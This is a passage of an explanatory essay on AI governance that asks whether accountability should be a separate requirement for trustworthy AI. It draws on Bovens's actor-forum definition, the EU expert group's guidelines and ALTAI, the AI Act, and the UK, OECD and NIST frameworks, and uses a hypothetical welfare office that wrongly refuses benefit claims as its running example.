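# Accountability as a separate requirement for trustworthy AI: audits, redress and reporting

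## What accountability means and how it became a requirement for AI

Accountability in artificial intelligence (AI) governance concerns who must answer for what an AI system does, to whom they must answer, and what consequences they can face if their answer is inadequate. Organisations use AI to screen job applicants, price insurance and decide claims for public benefits. A person harmed by one of these decisions often cannot tell whether the fault lies with the company that wrote the software, the organisation that bought it or the official who issued the decision. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed accountability as the last of seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", which it defined as lawful, ethical and robust. The other six cover human oversight of AI systems, their robustness and safety, privacy and the governance of data, transparency, fairness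 towards different groups of people, and the well-being of society and the environment.

Not everyone agrees that accountability should be a separate requirement. If it is, an organisation can meet the other six, with a system that is safe, fair and private, and still fail this one because nobody outside can make the organisation explain itself. Some see accountability as a feature of how an organisation meets the other six, with no content of its own. Others would remove it from lists of requirements for AI and leave it to courts, regulators and legislation. Choosing between these views requires a definition precise enough to show when accountability is missing, and people ordinarily use the word very loosely.

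### Actor and forum

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, found the word used just as loosely when he asked whether the institutions of the European Union (EU) lacked accountability. He complained that it had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) therefore defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

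The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum need not employ the actor or have delegated any power to it. For example, an official must answer to a court that did not hire them. In practice, giving an account has three stages: the actor tells the forum what it did, the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and the forum passes judgement.

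Each element rules out something that people often call accountability. A press release does not qualify, because it goes to the general public and nobody in particular can question it. An account that the actor was free to withhold does not qualify either. Bovens does allow for informal and even self-imposed obligations, and gives voluntary audits as an example. This fits a little awkwardly with the rest, because a company that orders an audit of its own AI system can usually also set the audit's scope and withhold the result.

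Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom, for whom the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums sometimes give rewards, and because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at securing redress. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequences. For example, an audit office can expose waste but cannot stop it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. This matters for AI because an outside auditor who examines a hiring system seldom has any power over the company that built it, so the consequences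 for the company depend on who reads the auditor's report and what they can do.

Accountability in this sense also requires the actor to account for its conduct after the fact. Consulting the public before a decision may improve the decision or make it more legitimate, but Bovens classes this as participation because it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. He grants that the two can be hard to separate in practice, and that accountability also serves a preventive purpose. By this test, an impact assessment that a developer writes before launch is not yet an account, but it can become part of one if somebody can later compare it with what happened.

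Three years later, Bovens (2010) argued in *Two Concepts of Accountability* that people talk past each other because they use the word in two senses. Some treat accountability as a virtue, the willingness of officials or organisations to act openly, fairly and responsively. Others treat it as a mechanism, an institutional arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. He found the first usage especially in American debate and the second in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholarship. The virtue is easier to invoke than to define. Melvin Dubnick, a political scientist whose survey Bovens reports, counted between 50 and 70 bills with "accountability" in the title in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006. Most hardly used the word again, let alone defined it.

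An AI company can have the virtue of accountability without the mechanism, or the reverse. One firm publishes frank reports on its failures and compensates people promptly because its managers think that is right, but their successors could easily drop the practice. Another firm resents being questioned but must answer to a regulator that can fine it. Bovens thinks both concepts are useful but should be studied separately, because standards for the virtue vary with role, period and political outlook. The mechanism is easier to check, because one can find out whether a forum exists, what it may ask and what consequences it can trigger.

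O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) argue that the mechanism is too narrow because the image of the forum captures only part of how people become answerable to each other. They add two further spaces, the "agora", which they call primordial, and the "bazaar", which grows out of exchange at ground level. This may well be a richer account of life inside organisations. But for deciding whether a company or public office has to answer for an AI system, the narrow version has the advantage of allowing the answer to be no.

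### A wrongly refused benefit

Suppose a city's welfare office uses software to check housing benefit claims. The software counts a claimant's one-off back payment as monthly income, and the office refuses the claim. At least four things can happen next, and people who discuss AI tend not to distinguish between them.

An internal review may establish whether responsibility lay with the engineers who wrote the income rule or the caseworker who was supposed to check the result. The office can complete such a review without telling the claimant or anyone else outside. Liability concerns who owes what in law. The office may have to pay the missing months and perhaps damages, but it can settle the case without explaining how the error came about. Transparency would mean publishing the system's rules and error rates. The claimant could read them, but nobody would have to answer the claimant's questions,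 which is why Bovens counts transparency as only a prerequisite for accountability. Accountability means that the head of the office has to explain the refusal to an appeal tribunal or an ombudsman, answer questions about it, and face a finding that may lead to a reversal or a public reprimand.

Of the three neighbouring concepts, responsibility is the hardest to separate from accountability. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 publications and kept accountability as one of six requirements, but their summary of the problem reduces it to understanding who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. Their fuller description adds mechanisms for intervening when things go wrong. Neither version requires a forum. Translation adds to the confusion, because, as Bovens pointed out, French, German, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese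 had no exact equivalent of "accountability" and did not separate it from "responsibility". This is awkward for guidelines that the Commission offers in more than twenty languages.

### From ten requirements to seven

The guidelines grew out of an AI strategy that the Commission presented in April 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the work for the Commission, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), made up of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society organisations, some of whom later criticised the result in public. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and policy recommendations for governments. Many lists of principles already existed, and the group wanted to set out operational steps, partly because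 it worried that voluntary guidelines would otherwise become "an empty PR-exercise".

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The group derived ten requirements from five ethical principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability). Accountability came first because the group listed the requirements alphabetically to stress that all were equally important. In its one paragraph on accountability, the group wrote that good governance of AI should include accountability mechanisms, which could range from monetary compensation through no-fault insurance, to fault finding, to reconciliation without payment. The choice might depend on the weight of the activity and how autonomously the system acts. For example, money may make up for the mistake if a system misreads a medicine claim and wrongly refuses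 to reimburse it, but in a case of discrimination an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much.

That paragraph covers only what happens after harm has occurred. It doesn't mention examining the system, keeping records or raising an alarm, which the group had addressed elsewhere. The group placed auditability under the principle of explicability, its term for the need for both transparency and accountability. It defined an auditable system as one that could undergo a technical audit of the algorithm and a procedural audit of the data supply chain. The group discussed auditability again among the technical methods, alongside traceability, which means keeping records that let someone follow a decision back through the process that produced it. The group observed that such records may show how a decision was made even when they cannot show why.

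Redress was part of the principle of justice, under which users should have effective redress if harm occurs. Trade-offs appeared in the summary guidance, with two examples: openness about a system can help people misuse it, and finding and correcting bias can conflict with protecting privacy. Developers should communicate and document such conflicts. Reporting appeared in the draft checklist at the end, in a question about whether employees or third parties could report vulnerabilities, risks or biases and had a single contact point.

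That checklist was broader than the paragraph it was supposed to put into practice. Its accountability section began with the question of who is accountable if things go wrong, then covered external audits, ethics review boards and an "ethical oath". Other sections included closely related questions. Organisations had to consider to whom people could complain in both the privacy and non-discrimination sections, and who was ultimately responsible in the data governance section. Someone who believes that accountability runs through all the other requirements could have cited the draft's structure as a model.

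A six-week public consultation followed and drew more than 500 comments. The sharpest disagreement Smuha records was over whether to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Commenters also complained that the tone was too gloomy or too rosy. The final guidelines, which the group presented on 8 April 2019, had four principles instead of five and seven requirements instead of ten. Accountability had moved from first to last among the requirements and now included most of the scattered material, in four parts: auditability, the minimisation and reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress.

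### The four parts

PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, a page of guidance from a European research project on data ethics and law, gives the wording of the four parts. The parts differ a good deal in how much they require.

Auditability requires an organisation to enable others to assess its algorithms, data and design processes. Evaluation by internal and external auditors can increase trust, as can making their reports available. Systems that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical systems, should also be open to independent auditing. But the group said that information about business models and intellectual property need not always be openly available.

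The part on negative impacts sets the most requirements. The organisation must be able to report on the actions or decisions that contributed to an outcome, and to respond to the consequences. It should identify, assess, document and minimise possible harm, especially to people the system affects directly or indirectly. Whistleblowers, non-governmental organisations and trade unions need protection when they raise legitimate concerns. The group also recommended impact assessments before and during development and use, in proportion to the risk. It gave the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

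Trade-offs arise because the other requirements can conflict. An organisation should identify the interests and values at stake, openly acknowledge the conflict and weigh the options by their risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. It should then explain and document its choice. Whoever makes the decision must be accountable for it and keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form.

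Accountability includes redress when an AI system has an unjust adverse impact. Accessible mechanisms should ensure that redress is adequate, with particular attention to vulnerable people or groups.

The four parts supply much of what a forum would need to hold an actor to account. Audits and reports would inform it, and a trade-off record would give it a justification to test. The forum itself is harder to identify, because nobody in particular has the job of reading the trade-off record and rejecting it. The obligation to give an account is also weak, because the guidelines are voluntary. Redress does not fully substitute for consequences either. The welfare office can pay the claimant in full and face no questions, or a regulator can fine the office while the claimant still has no benefit. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a short official summary,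 includes only two of the four parts, auditability and redress.

### The assessment list

The guidelines came with a provisional list of questions, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. Feedback came from two questionnaires, an open online forum and fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), came out on 17 July 2020. It is a self-assessment checklist with two headings under accountability, where the guidelines had four parts.

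The two questions on auditability cover whether the organisation has set up mechanisms such as traceability and logging that make an audit easier, and whether independent third parties can audit the system. The remaining questions fall under risk management. The six main ones cover outside guidance or auditing, risk training, an ethics review board, a process for monitoring adherence to the list, a channel through which suppliers, users or workers can report problems, and "redress by design", meaning remedies that developers plan while building the system. Trade-off records are now a sub-question of the monitoring process. The organisation has to say whether that process covers conflicts between "the 6 aforementioned requirements", which are those other than accountability, and explains the decisions made about them.

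The accountability section of ALTAI still calls for well-reasoned and documented trade-offs, but it no longer contains the stricter statements that a system should not proceed where no acceptable trade-off exists and that the decision-maker is accountable for the choice. Risk management also differs from giving an account, because a company can manage its risks well for its own purposes without owing anyone an explanation.

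In its glossary, the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes accountability as the idea that one is responsible for one's actions and must be able to explain one's aims, motivations and reasons. This responsibility may rest on law or on an ethical standard without legal consequences. The group's example of the latter is a technology firm that stays out of facial recognition although it is not banned. In the terms Bovens used in 2010, this is accountability as a virtue, because the firm made a choice that many people would applaud but no forum had asked it to justify anything. Completing ALTAI, the group's assessment list, is similar because the organisation puts the questions to itself and assesses its own answers. The experts acknowledge this limit in their disclaimer and do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements.

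### Providers, deployers and dates under the AI Act

Binding rules came later with the EU AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, mentions the group's seven principles. The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it; the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users. In the housing benefit case, the software company is the provider, the welfare office is the deployer, and the claimant is neither. The Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever the firm is based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

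The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the European Commission describes as uses of AI that can pose serious risks to, for example, health and safety. These systems fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The second is AI inside products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover.

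The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Rules on prohibited practices, general-purpose AI models and transparency towards users already apply. A welfare office that uses software to refuse claims in December 2026 must still obey data protection and administrative law, but the Act's high-risk duties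 will not apply to it until December 2027 at the earliest.

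## The case for a separate requirement

The case for listing accountability separately rests on four premises:

1. The other six requirements mostly concern an AI system and its effects. Accountability concerns a relation between an organisation and those who may question it.
2. The other six mostly apply before anyone suffers harm. Redress begins afterwards.
3. The other six can conflict, so someone has to choose between them and record the choice.
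4. If the duty to answer for a system falls under every heading, each team can assume that another team is dealing with it, and nobody may actually do so.

The conclusion is that an organisation can meet every other requirement and still lack accountability. This rests mainly on the points about the accountability relation and redress, which the other six requirements seem to leave out. The points about conflict and ownership are more practical, and someone could accept both while still treating the separate heading as little more than a reminder.

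### Answering to someone else

In its summaries of the seven requirements, the European Commission says that AI systems should empower people, be resilient and secure, and benefit all human beings. Under accountability, it instead asks for mechanisms that ensure responsibility for the systems and their outcomes. The contrast isn't perfect, because the Commission also asks for mechanisms for human oversight and data governance, which are things that organisations do, but an organisation can run both entirely in-house.

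Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, explain why in-house arrangements fall short: "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all". They follow Bovens's definition, with "agent" in place of "actor", and give three conditions for accountability. The agent must recognise the forum's authority, the forum must be able to interrogate the agent, and its scrutiny must limit how the agent uses the power delegated to it. Interrogation separates accountability from moral responsibility, which people can exercise by judging themselves.

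They then break the relation down into seven parts: the field, the tasks, the agent, the forum, the standards, the process and the consequences. In their example, a bank that uses AI to grant loans has to answer to a customer for an algorithm that relied on discriminatory data. The customer asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised. The possible standards they list include fairness, transparency, privacy, human autonomy, sustainability and robustness, which are largely the other requirements under slightly different names. This is probably the best support for treating accountability as different in kind, because a bank could meet all of those standards without any customer or regulator being in a position to ask about them.

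Timing gives a narrower reason for making accountability a separate requirement. Novelli and colleagues distinguish proactive accountability, which sets requirements in advance, from reactive accountability, which starts once something has gone wrong. Robustness, one of the other six requirements, also covers what happens after a failure, because it includes a fallback plan. That plan might keep payments going when the software crashes, but it doesn't compensate a claimant whom the office wrongly refused last March. Accountability is partly proactive, since auditors can examine a system before launch, and Novelli and colleagues consider the expert group's guidelines mainly proactive. So timing is a good reason to separate redress from the other requirements but a much weaker one to separate auditability.

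### Conflicts and shared duties

A UK government white paper of March 2023 gave an example of two principles in conflict: it may be hard to assess whether an algorithm's outputs are fair without sensitive personal data about the people concerned. A welfare office that wants to compare error rates by ethnicity has to know its claimants' ethnicity. Its privacy staff may object to collecting this data, its fairness staff may insist, and both would be applying their own requirement correctly. Somebody above them has to decide, but that decision doesn't necessarily belong under accountability. The UK government has an accountability principle, yet it left such conflicts to the judgement of regulators.

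When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders cannot easily tell who was responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is the source of the worry that a shared duty ends up with nobody. Novelli and colleagues add that no contributor may feel obliged to prevent harm. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) think that generative AI makes the problem worse, because one company builds a model, others adapt it and still others sell access to it.

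However, the premise is about headings in a document, while many hands is a problem about people and companies. The closest thing to evidence is a comparison of earlier catalogues of AI metrics by Xia and colleagues, who found no metrics for accountability in the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or in the catalogue of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Both concentrated on measurable properties of models, such as accuracy. This suggests that people can easily leave out accountability when they turn principles into measurements. But the OECD's AI principles already listed accountability separately, so a heading was not enough to prevent the omission.

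### 100,000 decisions

Suppose the welfare office's software decides 100,000 housing benefit claims in a year and gets 99% of them right, with the same error rate for every group the office compares. It still decides 1,000 claims wrongly, even though the office keeps personal data secure, has caseworkers monitoring the software, and has published full documentation of its data, rules and test results.

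Some of those errors would be overpayments, but this example treats them all as wrongful refusals. If the office refused 20,000 claims, one refusal in twenty was wrong, even though the system is 99% accurate. The office can know this from its test results without knowing which 1,000 refusals to reverse. Raising accuracy to 99.9% would help, but 100 people would still not get money they were owed. Equal error rates across groups would spread the mistakes evenly without correcting any of them. A group that makes up a tenth of claimants would still get about 100 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals.

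Most of the other requirements set standards for the system as a whole, and a system can meet them while getting an individual case wrong. Each of the 1,000 claimants needs someone who must listen to them, look at their file and either defend the refusal or reverse it. The office also needs to answer to somebody for continuing to use software that it expects to make these errors. The other six requirements do not appear to specify who should fill either role.

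### Whether another requirement already covers the case

Human oversight is the most obvious candidate. A caseworker who checked every refusal might catch many of the errors. But the 99% could already include those corrections, and a caseworker who supervises software for the office doesn't owe the claimant an explanation. Some writers define human oversight more broadly. Kowald and colleagues say that users should be able to question an AI system, and one of their examples of human control is a regulator setting ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare, which gives an outside body a role in oversight. But a regulator can write guidelines without hearing any complaints, and a claimant who can question the software still can't make the head of the office answer.

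If the office lets claimants ask a caseworker to reconsider, and the caseworker can reverse the refusal, then the 1,000 do have a remedy, and the office may well file it under human oversight. A defender of the separate requirement can reply that this is part of an accountability mechanism under another name. That reply is fair only up to a point, because anyone can win the argument by relabelling whatever fills the gap. A better test is whether an office could meet the oversight requirement, as the Commission describes it, without hearing any claimant. It could, by having staff monitor the software and step in when they see a fault.

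Transparency helps the claimant more. The Commission wants organisations to explain decisions in a way suited to the person concerned, so the claimant could learn of the mistake about the back payment. Without that explanation, the decision would be hard to challenge. The UK government's guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), calls transparency necessary for the proper implementation of all its other principles. But the office can explain exactly why it refused the claim, agree that the reason was wrong and leave the refusal in place.

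Of the alternatives to a separate accountability requirement, procedural fairness is the hardest to dismiss. The expert group's guidelines include a procedural side in their principle of fairness, which a blog summary, *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), quotes as the capacity to "contest and seek effective redress". Someone who can do that has much of what accountability offers. One could answer that this capacity belongs to the group's broad principle of fairness, while its fairness requirement, as the Commission summarises it, covers unfair bias, accessibility and stakeholder involvement. Among its requirements, the group put redress under accountability.

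That answer shows only which heading the group chose for redress. The group could have moved it under fairness, and the six requirements would then have covered much of what the 1,000 claimants need. The office would still need someone to hear challenges and reverse wrong refusals, and it could fail at this even if its error rates were perfectly equal. The example is therefore good evidence that redress has distinct content, but weaker evidence that this content needs a heading called accountability.

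### How supporters divide it

Lechterman (2022) notes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that several prominent scholars regard accountability as the key to governing AI. But someone can believe this and still think that accountability is part of every other requirement rather than a separate one.

Kowald and colleagues support a separate requirement more clearly. They treat safety, sustainability, societal well-being and data governance as "overarching aspects" that underpin the requirements. They could have put accountability in that group, but they kept it separate. They don't argue for this at any length, so their choice is better evidence of how people in the field sort the literature than of how they should sort it.

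Novelli and colleagues only partly support a separate requirement. Their definition supplies much of the case for one, but they observe that the expert group used "accountability" both for a principle that secures compliance with the other requirements, which they call a meta-principle, and for a set of practices such as audit, risk management and redress. They propose asking which goal a policy serves: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight or enforcement. They think policymakers who leave the goal vague also hide the political choices involved. Compliance overlaps most with the other six requirements, and enforcement overlaps least because it concerns the consequences an organisation faces.

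Xia and colleagues, most of whom worked at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, divide accountability into three facets:

- *Responsibility* establishes who is accountable to whom.
- *Auditability* establishes what they are accountable for, by letting others assess decisions against set criteria and evidence.
- *Redressability* covers how to put things right when an action has led to harm.

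For the 100,000 claims, responsibility would mean naming the manager who answers for the software and the body that manager answers to. Auditability would let an examiner trace the wrongful refusals to the income rule. Redressability would mean the claimants get their money. An office could easily manage one of these without the others, for example by paying everyone who complains but never finding the faulty rule.

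The team reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents and drew eleven measures of good process from them. It had chosen the three facets before sorting the material, so the review shows that the literature can be fitted to the scheme, but not that it divides this way on its own. Most of the measures are yes-or-no questions, so an office could truthfully report that it has a complaints procedure even if no complaint ever succeeds. The scheme has no separate facet for trade-offs, which the expert group had made one of its four parts.

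### The British and Australian lists

The UK government's white paper set out five principles for regulators to apply in their own sectors. Three concern safety, transparency and fairness. The other two are "accountability and governance" and "contestability and redress".

The accountability principle is mostly about internal management, despite its name. The government wants clear lines of accountability across a system's life, and it defines accountability as the expectation that organisations will take appropriate measures to keep their systems working properly. It mentions documentation, impact assessments and, where appropriate, audits. Under the contestability and redress principle, users and other affected people should be able to challenge a decision that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm.

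Separating accountability from redress makes sense because either can fail without the other. An office might have a named owner for every component and no way for claimants to appeal. Another might have an excellent appeal tribunal that reverses 50 refusals while nobody fixes the income rule that caused the other 950. The drawback is that an organisation could meet the UK government's version of accountability without answering to anyone outside. The government's version of redress was also modest, because the white paper said the approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

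Australia's eight AI ethics principles likewise treat contestability and accountability separately. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) used the principles to sort 245 questions for assessing the risks of AI projects. This shows that researchers at the national science agency were using the principles in 2024, but it is not evidence that Australian ministers or regulators rely on them in 2026.

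The UK still uses its five principles, but they have no legal force of their own. The law firm CMS says in *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* that the present government has continued its predecessor's approach of leaving AI to existing regulators. The white paper anticipated a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, once parliamentary time allowed. Another law firm, HSF Kramer, notes that the UK has no dedicated AI regulation.

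In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published it as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan's department had written that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", and the minister confirmed that this included government departments. That assurance would not help the 1,000 claimants, whose claims were refused wrongly but without discrimination. They would have to rely on ordinary benefits law.

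The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed in September and listed the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections. According to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), the committee named three principles as fundamental: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy. That list gives remedy the same standing as fairness and privacy, as supporters of a separate requirement would. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared when the campaigners wrote on 1 December. A day later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law.

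## The case for treating accountability as a property of the other requirements

The case for treating accountability as a cross-cutting property starts from the point that one is always accountable for something. An appeal tribunal that hears a housing benefit case asks whether the refusal was correct, whether a caseworker looked at the file and whether the welfare office used the right data, not whether the office is accountable in general. These questions come from the requirements of robustness, human oversight, and privacy and data governance. If nobody had set standards of safety, privacy or fairness, the tribunal would have nothing to judge the office against.

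An organisation also tends to answer to different bodies for different things. A data protection authority may inspect how the office stores claimants' records and a tribunal may hear appeals against refusals, while nobody checks how much electricity the software uses. The office is then accountable for privacy and for individual errors but not for its environmental impact. A single answer under an accountability heading could easily hide this gap, whereas asking "who can question us about this?" under each of the other six requirements would reveal it. This is probably the best argument for the cross-cutting view, because it follows from the definition of accountability as a relation with a forum.

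Another argument is practical, since accountability depends on records made while the other work is being done. To explain a refusal from last March, the office needs the log from last March, and the people who test the software for bias have to record what they try as they go. If accountability has its own box on a form, staff may put it off until the system is finished and some of the people who made the choices have left. They can then fill the box with a manager's name and the address of a complaints inbox. This is a prediction about how offices behave, however, and it is about as plausible that a duty placed under every heading ends up with nobody.

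The claim that accountability is empty without the other requirements is also ambiguous. A forum needs standards to apply, but an organisation can be accountable for standards it doesn't meet. If a court makes an office explain its badly biased software and then fines it, the office is both accountable and unfair. Similarly, courts would have little to do without a criminal code, but a country that has a code still needs courts. So the argument shows that accountability depends on the other requirements for the standards a forum applies, but not that an organisation which meets those requirements is thereby accountable.

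### A duty to demonstrate

The cross-cutting view has legal force in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1) contains six principles for handling personal data: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; data minimisation; accuracy; storage limitation; and integrity and confidentiality. Article 5(2) uses "accountability" to mean that the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for complying with those principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does.

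What the controller has to demonstrate depends on the principle. For storage limitation it might produce deletion logs, and for confidentiality a list of who has access to the files. Without the six principles the controller would have nothing to demonstrate, as supporters of the cross-cutting view would expect.

But a controller can also breach Article 5(2) without breaching the other principles. Suppose the welfare office deletes every file on time and keeps the rest secure, but has no records of doing so. An inspector might establish from the servers that the office had followed both principles, but the office would still have breached Article 5(2) because it could not show this itself. The GDPR therefore supports the cross-cutting view that accountability gets its content from the other requirements, and also the separate-requirement view that an organisation can fail at accountability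 while meeting all the others.

In the glossary of its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, the expert group illustrated accountability required by law with the GDPR's duty to have security measures against data breaches and to report if they fail. Only the reporting involves giving an account to anyone. Having the measures is ordinary data security, which the group had already covered in its requirements on robustness and privacy.

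The OECD also defined accountability through its other principles, although it listed accountability as a separate principle. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, contains five principles. The first four cover well-being, human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency and robustness. Under principle 1.5, "AI actors", meaning those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, should be accountable for its proper functioning and "for the respect of the above principles". The principle contained nothing else until it was revised in 2024.

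The OECD's commentary *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains why the organisation chose the word "accountability" over "liability" and "responsibility". It uses "liability" for adverse legal consequences and "responsibility" for a causal link between an actor and an outcome. "Accountability" is the expectation that organisations will keep their systems working properly and show that they do, for example by documenting key decisions or by "conducting or allowing auditing where justified". This expectation can come from a company's own management practices, and the OECD doesn't specify whom the company should show. It puts the information that people need to challenge a harmful output under transparency. A company could therefore follow much of principle 1.5 by keeping good records for its own directors, which falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

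### NIST's vertical box

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents accountability as cutting across the other requirements. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: "valid and reliable", "safe", "secure and resilient", "explainable and interpretable", "privacy-enhanced", "fair with harmful bias managed", and "accountable and transparent". In the chapter's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the others, and "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside them "because it relates to all other characteristics".

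The text accompanying the box covers design decisions, training data, model training, intended uses, and who made deployment decisions, when and how. NIST observes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is any of these. This is a good reason to treat transparency as cross-cutting. A team cannot show an outsider that its software is fair if it has no record of the training data.

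This is a weaker reason to treat accountability the same way. NIST writes that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency, but most of the passage is about transparency. It doesn't define accountability there or name anyone to whom an organisation must answer. Each can also exist without the other. Publishing information doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about it, and a regulator can question a company in private and fine it without the public learning anything about the system. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft table comparing the framework with four other documents, has one row for "accountable and transparent", even though the OECD treats accountability and transparency as two principles.

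The diagram could also change, and its vertical box may not survive. NIST reformulated the characteristics in a second draft in August 2022. *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, counts this among the most significant changes in that draft. The final version followed in January 2023. According to NIST's main web page for it, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework is voluntary and NIST is now revising it.

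The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the American agency that supervises national banks, divides the subject differently. Its framework for examiners who assess banks' use of advanced AI lists sixteen components, including "Governance & Accountability", "Documentation & Auditability", "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" and "Reporting & Transparency" (OCC, 2026). Examiners are themselves a forum to which banks answer, and they may find it easier to work through separate headings than to look for accountability inside every other component. But the OCC also lists privacy, testing and cybersecurity separately, so the separate headings may only reflect a preference for long checklists.

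### Evaluating accountability through the rest

ALTAI's question about conflicts between "the 6 aforementioned requirements" fits the cross-cutting view. By leaving accountability out of the possible conflicts, the expert group implied that it is the process for settling them rather than another interest to weigh. The group's questions about third-party audits, outside reports of problems and redress fit less well, because they do not repeat anything in the other six requirements.

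Accountability can conflict with the other requirements in practice. A log that lets a tribunal reconstruct a refusal contains the claimant's income and perhaps details of a disability. The tribunal needs the office to keep the log, while the privacy staff want to delete it as soon as they can. NIST acknowledges other drawbacks, and advises organisations to consider the resources that transparency and accountability measures take and the need to protect proprietary information. Accountability could hardly conflict with privacy if it were only a feature of how the office protects privacy. A supporter of the cross-cutting view could answer that the conflict is really between privacy and transparency, since traceability is often counted as part of transparency. That answer works for the log, but less well for a tribunal's power to call the head of the office as a witness.

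Few researchers have stated the cross-cutting view as directly as Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) in *Trustworthy AI*, a review from the Chinese online retailer JD.com. They describe ways to evaluate robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness and privacy. For example, testers can measure robustness by how often attacks on a system succeed, and fairness by comparing how often it selects equally qualified men and women. The review then presents accountability as "a holistic evaluation throughout the above requirements". On this view, those who build and run a system must justify its design, implementation and operation as aligned with human values, and their accountability is measured by how far others can evaluate the system against the other requirements.

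One advantage is that a team can work on accountability with the same tests it uses for everything else. But accountability also inherits the gaps in those tests. Li and colleagues report that there is no direct quantitative measure of explainability, so on their approach the part of accountability that concerns explanations is equally hard to measure. A more serious problem is that "can be evaluated" describes the system and its documents. A company could build a system that any competent outsider could evaluate and then never give one access. Li and colleagues do include auditing, in which someone reviews and assesses the justification, but their measure would not show whether an audit took place or led to anything.

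### Accountability as the whole

A stronger version of the view makes accountability the whole and the other requirements its parts. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, took this approach for FAT/ML, a research community concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. They describe accountability as including an obligation to report, explain or justify algorithmic decisions and to mitigate harm. Five principles follow from it:

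- *Responsibility*: provide redress that people outside the organisation can see and use, and name someone inside who must fix problems in good time.
- *Explainability*: explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms.
- *Accuracy*: identify and log sources of error and uncertainty.
- *Auditability*: let interested third parties probe and review the algorithm, through documentation, technical access and permissive terms of use.
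- *Fairness*: avoid discriminatory or unjust effects across groups.

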